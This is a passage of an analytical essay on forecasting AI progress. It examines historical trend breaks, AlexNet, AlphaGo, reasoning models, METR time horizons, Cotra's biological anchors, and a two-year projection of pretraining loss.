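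The comparison with mathematics is weaker because a new training method, unlike a proof, may need many experiments, some of them at large scale. Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments. Mowshowitz also doubts how closely the mathematical results depend on loss, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. It is poor evidence against Pachocki that Prime Intellect's agents failed to find new ideas for optimizers in May 2026. Some of them used GPT-5.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-4.5, and according to him the mathematical breakthroughs began only at a much lower loss.

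Many small improvements found in quick succession could add up to a significant gain. Twenty overlooked improvements, each equivalent to 1.2 times as much training compute, would multiply to about 38-fold if they combined perfectly, and to less if they overlapped as the parts of a transformer do. If they combined perfectly and the loss floor is 0.5, they would lower OpenAI's loss from 0.76 to below 0.69 without extra training compute. If the floor is 0.6, they would cover less than two-thirds of that distance on a logarithmic scale of compute, and the rest would have to come from larger training runs or a much bigger idea.

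## How often new methods have broken the trend

OpenAI's loss series covers only 13 models, too few to show how often progress breaks from its trend. Other technologies have much longer records, and researchers have compared several famous AI advances with the trends that preceded them.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. It found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a century. Many of these jumps came from patchy records, where almost any new point would look surprising. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century from a clear earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

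Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that large, clear jumps came only about once in a thousand years per trend on average and accounted for 14% of progress. Technology in general probably jumps less often, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The study didn't count jumps of two or three years' worth of progress, so its rate is no guide to how often those happen, but the circumstances of the larger jumps are still informative.

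Jumps were far more common in side features of a product than in how well it served its main purpose. Sixteen trends in features such as the size of ships had an average of 4.6 jumps each. Six trends in how well products served their main purpose had two jumps in total, each equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate. If AI is similar, scores on a narrow benchmark should jump more often than overall usefulness does.

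Some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology became able to compete on a measure for the first time. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking ocean liner. Planes kept getting faster, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one had the range to cross the ocean. That plane was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. A new AI architecture could surprise the field in the same way if it improved for years in small models before anyone trained a large one.

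Grace also noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Counterexamples include the *Great Eastern*, a ship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any before it. It was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The superconductor discovery seems to have made further improvements possible, while the ship seems more like a lucky early gain that later progress would have reached anyway.

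The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. The measured size of a jump can therefore depend more on the curve a forecaster extends than on the invention.

Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that recent innovations in AI architecture have been about as frequent and as uneven in size as earlier ones. Developers keep starting again with new architectures, which suggests that architecture matters. But Hanson expects it to have contributed less to progress than hardware, since algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware and architecture is only one part of them. He does not measure any individual innovation, so his claim needs checking against specific cases.

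### AlexNet and machine translation

The ImageNet competition was only two years old when AlexNet entered it in 2012. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of the test images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet, which combined several networks for the contest, mislabelled 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that improvement would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

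AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also calculates a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six years using its reciprocal. These measures are probably more sensible, because reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. But two earlier data points are too few to show which measure had been improving steadily.

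The faster progress after AlexNet mattered more than the jump itself. By 2015 the error rate was down to 4.5%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. It had fallen by about 35% a year since AlexNet, compared with 9% in the year before it. A forecaster who treated AlexNet as a one-off and assumed a return to the old rate would have predicted an error rate of nearly 13% for 2015.

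The switch to LSTMs, a type of neural network, produced hardly any jump in machine translation performance at first. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) date the first era of large language models to 2005, when researchers began using huge n-gram models to translate. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google tried LSTMs instead. Their system scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A standard older system scored 33.3, and the best older system scored 37.0.

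Two years later, Google reported that its new neural system made 60% fewer errors on simple sentences than the older system used in Google Translate. Users saw a sudden improvement, but researchers had already watched neural systems catch up with the older ones. Converting these figures into years of progress would require a record of how fast the older systems had been improving on the same tests.

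### AlphaGo and the choice of measure

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who expects AI to progress fairly smoothly, argued about AlphaGo with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects sudden breaks. Within a few hours of discussion, which also included Cotra, Christiano doubled his estimate of how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend.

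He first measured progress in stones, the handicap that a weaker Go player receives. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and one of those stones came from more computing power. By this measure, AlphaGo was almost exactly on trend.

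But DeepMind kept improving the program, and AlphaGo Zero (2017) was about another eight stones stronger. Christiano estimated that it was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of these to computing power, and concluded that it was about five years ahead.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit of Go strength in hindsight, to make progress look smooth. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. Christiano replied that his graph dated from before AlphaGo, but he repeated the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain in five years that would have taken 16 at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year.

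| Comparison with the programs of 2012 | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo in October 2015, in stones | About 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in stones, corrected for computing power | About 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in Elo, uncorrected | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Christiano's final estimate | About 10 |

The uncorrected figure of 11 years is too high, because at least two of those years came from hardware and games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in Elo. Christiano thought correcting for both would give seven to nine years, but his best guess overall was ten. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold falls within the range of these estimates, so whether AlphaGo Zero counts as a jump depends on fairly small corrections.

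The earlier trend is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, warning that early ratings are poor data because few programs played in human tournaments. The starting date matters too, because AlphaGo looks far more abrupt compared with a few flat years just before it than with a trend that starts in 1980. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander quotes the writer Gwern, who says that the older method of searching through possible moves had stagnated before AlphaGo.

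Christiano thinks AlphaGo jumped ahead of the trend because few people had worked seriously on Go. That left a lot of easy progress available, and DeepMind put much more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier Go program. Chess programs received more sustained effort, and their ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out to Grace. Christiano expects fewer jumps like AlphaGo as AI becomes a larger industry.

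In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. If small additions to known methods can do that, a record of gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee gradual gains in ability. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that such breaks are common in fields where thousands of people compete to make the same additions. Reasoning models are a better test, because they appeared when language models were already a huge industry.

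### Reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and test scores of earlier GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9-fold. When they included other tests and Anthropic's Claude models, their central estimate was about 10-fold, with a range from 1-fold to 100-fold.

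On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model write more before it answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with this extended thinking, so part of the apparent gain came from extra computing power used after training. The estimates also depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. They leave out other improvements in pretraining, and that omission could make the gain look too small.

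The gain varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken benefited little. Mathematics benefited greatly, probably because answers are easy to check automatically and companies had worked hard on it.

A tenfold gain equals 2.3 years of algorithmic progress at the rate of 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023. But training compute also grows, and if effective compute, which combines the two, grows twelvefold a year, the same gain equals only about 11 months of progress. The first figure is the right one for forecasting algorithmic progress, and the second for forecasting how capable the next models will be. By either measure, reasoning models were a clear advance but much smaller than the largest jumps in AI Impacts' study.

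As with AlexNet, progress seems to have become faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, and the programming benchmark WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added later models.

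On the first three measures, progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training them for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

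The change in slope matters more than the initial jump. If progress is 2.5 times as fast, five years produce as much progress as 12.5 years at the old rate, which puts it 7.5 years ahead of the old trend even without the jump. But the evidence for a steeper slope is weaker than the evidence for some kind of speed-up. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and companies were increasing both reinforcement learning and the computing power used to generate answers at the same time. All three measures also focus on programming and mathematics. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss came more than a year later, so it was a separate break.

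Christiano expects jumps to become rarer as an industry grows, and this evidence only partly supports him. On most measures, reasoning models produced a smaller jump than AlphaGo Zero did, and they built on existing language models. But the rate of progress in a large, well-funded industry changed within about a year, and a forecaster who expected the old trend to continue would soon have been badly wrong.

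### Would a new paradigm arrive suddenly?

Steven Byrnes expects a far larger break. In 2025 he argued that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain, eventually will. He guesses that it could be trained to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research and about two calendar years.

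Byrnes expects so little warning mainly because language models learn by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself. Imitation produces useful results early, but Byrnes thinks it can't go far beyond existing human knowledge. The brain-like system would look useless for most of its development, especially next to good language models. By the time it could do something they couldn't, most of the work would be finished. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

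Ryan Greenblatt replied that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers would combine them with language models and imitation to get results early, even if the brain doesn't work that way. The new method would then blend into existing trends, perhaps making them steeper. He also expects the new method to work first in a huge data centre, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

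Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with Go. He estimates that DeepMind's self-taught program gained two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in compute. Improving from the level of a skilled player to far above the best human would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems near the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

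The dispute depends heavily on how much compute the new method needs when it first works. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a 300-fold increase takes about four years and a 40,000-fold increase more than seven. A method that first worked at the scale of the largest data centres would therefore improve over several years. But if Byrnes is right and it first worked on a single gaming card, existing data centres could supply a 40,000-fold increase almost immediately. He bases his compute estimate on a theory of how the brain works that nobody has yet turned into a comparable AI system, so the estimate is weak evidence for a forecast.

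Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to help find new methods only as much as ordinary software tools do. If the models turn out to be capable researchers, they might find the next method while it is still weak.

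Another participant argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. Developers should then be able to benefit from some parts before they have them all. The reply was that people copying a finished machine may not add the parts in that order, so a copied steam engine, for example, may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

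The researcher Thane Ruthenis points out that a design can change abruptly while performance changes smoothly. Transformers, for example, did not come from a series of small adjustments to older neural networks. But a new design often starts out promising but performs poorly, people tinker with it, and companies adopt it as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Performance then stays on a fairly smooth curve even though the technology has been replaced.

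Machine translation followed this pattern closely. The transformer fits it less well because, by the regression estimate, its advantage over LSTMs was worth about two years of progress at the compute researchers were already using. Performance can also jump if a threshold at first keeps a new design out of the comparison, as happened with planes. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* similarly frames the disagreement as whether early advanced AI will come mainly from existing systems improving along their current curves or from new systems on steeper ones.

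None of the AI cases resembles what Byrnes describes, and most look more like what Greenblatt expects. Byrnes could answer that they were all changes within the same broad approach, so they are weak evidence about a different approach. That may be true, but then his forecast also has almost no track record to support it.

### How soon a successor might come

In an Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, Scott Alexander estimates when a successor to the transformer might appear. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to continue for about as long as they have already lasted.

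The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the transformer's life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A method of age a lasts at least t more years only if that fraction is no more than a/(a + t), so the chance of a successor within t years is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Based on the transformer's age of nine years, the chance of a comparable advance is 25% within three years, 36% within five and 50% within nine. For deep learning as a whole, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should see a substantial chance of one by the early 2030s.

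His list of earlier landmarks (multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017) allows a rough test of the rule. If used continuously from 1967 to 2017, with the clock restarted in 2010, the rule would have given an average 24% chance of a new landmark within three years. A landmark was that close only 12% of the time. Most of the error comes from periods when the current method was very new, because the rule then puts the chance of a successor near 100%. For methods at least nine years old, the average forecast was 12% and the actual figure was 9%. These are reasonably close, but the comparison rests on a single succession.

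The choice of landmarks has a larger effect. Alexander's list also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Ho and Berg's estimate of the gain from reasoning models is at least as large as the 7-fold gain that a regression gave for the transformer. If reasoning counts as a comparable advance, the time since the last advance is measured from 2024, and the chance of another within three years is 60%, compared with 25% if only a replacement for the transformer counts. A forecaster interested in capability should probably count both kinds of advance.

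Lindy's law also implies that a successor becomes less likely in any given year as a method gets older. That conflicts with the search model, in which exponentially growing effort keeps the chance of a new record about the same every year. Alexander recognises the problem and treats his estimate as an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to help. If language models have had two large advances since 2012, the transformer and reasoning, the rate is about one every seven years. If that rate is constant, the chance of another is 35% within three years and 51% within five. Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they suggest that 25% is a little low for an advance of that size.

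These are the chances that a new method arrives. Its effect on capability depends on how quickly companies can use it. Alexander notes that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up. Today's companies already have the computing power, so they could train a large version of a new design almost at once. This is in tension with his argument that a new paradigm would continue at the old one's pace, because slow scaling helped spread the transformer's gains over several years. A successor with a similarly steep scaling curve could deliver most of its gain in its first large training run.

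## How well past extrapolations predicted later gains

Several published forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. They range from predictions of a single model's loss to predictions of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Forecasts were generally more accurate when they stayed closer to what the forecasters had already measured.

### GPT-4's loss

In 2022, shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's final loss, according to the company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They had trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured each model's loss on company code that was not in the training data. They fitted a scaling law to these results, including a minimum below which loss would not fall, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction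 almost exactly.

Four orders of magnitude is a long extrapolation. With an exponent of 0.1, the reducible loss would fall by 60% over that range. But OpenAI had deliberately made the forecast easier, stating that a large focus of the project was a training system "that scales predictably" (quoted in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). The small models shared GPT-4's methods, so the result shows how well the fixed-architecture model works when little changes except scale. It is also a single success, and companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

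A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, but not when anyone will use that much compute. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4. A forecaster in 2023 who had OpenAI's curve and assumed the usual growth in compute would have predicted a much lower loss by 2025 than OpenAI reached, even if the curve was exactly right.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming exercises in a test called HumanEval. Most predictions were accurate, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. A simple extrapolation would have failed on another test, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

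### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests turn a model's predictions into a score. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The tester then compares this with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer and gives full credit if the correct answer has the highest probability, and none otherwise.

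One study compared how closely several measures of performance followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was measured relative to the wrong answers, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further.

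Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the same wrong answer 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. A scaling law for loss can predict the correct answer's rise from 2% to 4%, but not the wrong answer's rise from 1% to 5%.

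Giving models partial credit does not make their scores easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from a perfect answer, and found it no easier to predict than the probabilities themselves. They suggest also fitting scaling laws to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers.

These correlations are for individual questions, and much of the noise should cancel out in an average. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. A forecaster should therefore trust a predicted average over many tests more than a predicted score on one.

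### Predictions across model families

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) used the test scores of about 100 public models, without training new ones, to look for scaling laws that hold across model families. A few factors explained most of the differences in scores. Within a family, these factors rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The paper uses an S-shaped curve to convert the factors into a score on a harder task.

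The researchers fitted these curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. Abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in fact followed smooth curves. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, on tasks that take many steps, from its scores on simpler tests.

However, the stronger models already existed, so this was not a forecast of the future. To predict how a model that nobody has trained will perform, a forecaster has to guess the efficiency of its model family, which algorithmic progress changes. The method is more useful for estimating what a model with known scores can do than for predicting when a better one will arrive.

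### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon trend does yield predictions about dates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. For each AI model, it fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third.

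In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend from there gives roughly three and a half hours by February 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the actual figure was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end of that interval is above the forecast. Opus 4.6 was about a year ahead of the trend, and the interval puts its lead between four months and a little over two years.

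METR said in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only six models. After METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the doubling time was still 196 days for the trend since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for those two recent periods, so changing the tasks alone shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) chose a doubling time of about three and a half months as a compromise between the recent trends, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

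Forecasters who expected a break from the trend had mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. The arguments were right that progress would speed up, but anyone who used them to forecast a date would have been badly wrong.

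In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought this was much too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

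It is hard to say who was right because the best models now exceed what METR's tests can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Naam describes a later chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling would give about 18 hours by November 2026, and a three-and-a-half-month doubling about 57. Todd's figure is between the two and within Cotra's range, but he inferred it from Anthropic's capability index, so it doesn't show whether growth has slowed.

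METR released a new version of the test, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026. The announcement's title describes the problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

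### What a doubling means

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports METR's rate of growth more than its exact horizons. It accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR tested were unusually fast or slow. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could change the doubling time too.

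How hard it is to multiply the time horizon by a given factor depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their rapid gains there probably exaggerate the speed-up in trends that start in 2023 or 2024. Those gains can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve.

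The level is a much less reliable guide to work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to each project, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also messier, and often no program can check the result.

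METR's original trend has predicted the growth rate better than the level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March. In October, they completed 46% of tasks of that length and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete at a fairly low success rate, 23%, therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend. Researchers may have given the agents different tasks by October, and Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. Even so, forecasts of the effect on AI research should take the growth rate from METR's trend and the starting level from companies' own work.

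### Biological anchors

The best-known long-range forecast is Cotra's "biological anchors" report from 2020, which estimated when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. She estimated how much training compute this would take, using comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in the evolution of animals, and then projected how fast effective compute would grow. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

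In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares the assumptions in Cotra's report with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and on the price of computing power. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%, which means tripling each year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of her underestimate of growth in effective compute.

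Small differences in the yearly growth rate greatly change how long it takes to close a gap this large. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, was about twelve orders of magnitude short of the compute in question. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's figure for image recognition, about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered it because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a general ability that no model has yet. This adjustment caused about a third of the error in her rate. The rest came from the original figure, which Alexander thinks was too low because matching AlexNet was an easy target that left methods less room to improve. Scale-dependent gains could also have contributed, since a measurement at AlexNet's level leaves out improvements that appear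 only in much larger models.

The threefold rate is itself uncertain. If Whitfill's correction applied in full, even Cotra's 30% would have been too high, though that is unlikely.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this weakness early on and argued that the whole forecast depended on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have been ranges. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

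In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up research, which brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with corrected inputs from Epoch AI and got 2030. This change mostly shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Alexander treats the result as a sign that the method was sound, but 2030 has not arrived, and the new date agrees only with other forecasts.

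Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because, as Alexander describes it, he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900. He also argued that if known methods would not reach AGI until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one sooner. Alexander replies that no such method has appeared since 2020. He sees one clear break in that time, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but considers it too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. In his view, Yudkowsky was right that the predicted date was too late but has so far been wrong about why.

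That seems a fair score for the first six years, though it is weak evidence about the next ten. Researchers can convert a new method into effective compute after the fact by estimating how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to match it. This conversion doesn't help anyone predict the method. And if the old methods could not produce some ability at any scale, the conversion would fail, as Yudkowsky expects.

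| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 2022 | Months, and 10,000 times more compute | A point on the fitted curve | Almost exactly right |
| Observational scaling laws | 2024 | None, since the models already existed | Scores of stronger models | Mostly accurate |
| METR's trend since 2019 | March 2025 | 11 months | About 3.5 hours | About 12 hours |
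| Cotra on time horizons | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | 12 hours by February, no reliable later measurement |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | One to two years | Return to seven-month doubling | Unclear |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | About 30 years | 3.6-fold yearly growth, AGI in the 2050s | 10.7-fold growth, AGI date probably too late |

### A two-year projection

The same arithmetic can project pretraining loss from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Every input below is an assumption:

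- The scaling exponent is 0.1, and the loss floor does not change.
- Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for leading models.
- Better methods add a constant 2.8-fold a year, close to the rate from regressions on published models.
- A successor to the transformer has an 18% chance of arriving within two years, which is what Lindy's law gives for a nine-year-old design.
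- If a successor arrives, developers adopt it at once, and it is worth either 7.2 times the compute (the regression estimate for the transformer) or 100 times.

Over two years, compute grows by a factor of 4.1², or about 17, and methods improve by a factor of 2.8², or about 8. Together they multiply effective compute by about 132. This leaves 132^(−0.1), or 61%, of the reducible loss, a 39% drop.

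| Scenario | Growth in effective compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, same methods | 17-fold | 25% |
| More compute and better methods | 132-fold | 39% |
| Compute frozen, methods keep improving | 8-fold | 19% |
| Compute frozen, all gains scale-dependent, no new discovery | None | 0% |
| More compute, better methods and a 7.2-fold successor | 950-fold | 50% |
| More compute, better methods and a 100-fold successor | 13,000-fold | 61% |

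The two scenarios with frozen compute differ only in whether the 2.8-fold gain comes from new methods that help at today's scale or from using known methods in larger models. When compute grows, the same uncertainty puts the fall between 25% and 39%, because a transformer's scaling law already includes the benefit of its steeper curve.

The possible successor barely changes the average forecast. An 82% chance of a 39% fall and an 18% chance of a 50% fall average to 41%, or 43% if the successor is worth 100 times the compute. The 90th percentile changes much more, from 39% to at least 50%, since the chance of a successor is greater than 10%. These estimates may count some progress twice, because the 2.8-fold rate comes from a period that included the switch to transformers. A successor that arrives in late 2028 would have no time to affect the result.

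Ordinary uncertainty is at least as important. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, loss falls by 30%, and at 10-fold it falls by 52%. With the original growth rates, an exponent of 0.05 gives a 22% fall and an exponent of 0.15 gives 52%. The rates may also change. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If AI help sped up improvement in methods by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain would be about 7-fold and loss would fall by 49%, almost as much as with a 7.2-fold successor.

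The 39% fall in loss above the floor would take OpenAI's loss from 0.76 to about 0.66 if the floor is assumed to be 0.5, or to 0.70 if it is assumed to be 0.6. A successor would lower the 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.63. Extending the rate that METR measured for 2026 in a straight line would instead give 0.45, which is below both assumed floors, so that rate could not last two years unless the true floor is lower. Even a correct forecast of loss would not establish what the models could do, because OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which losses.
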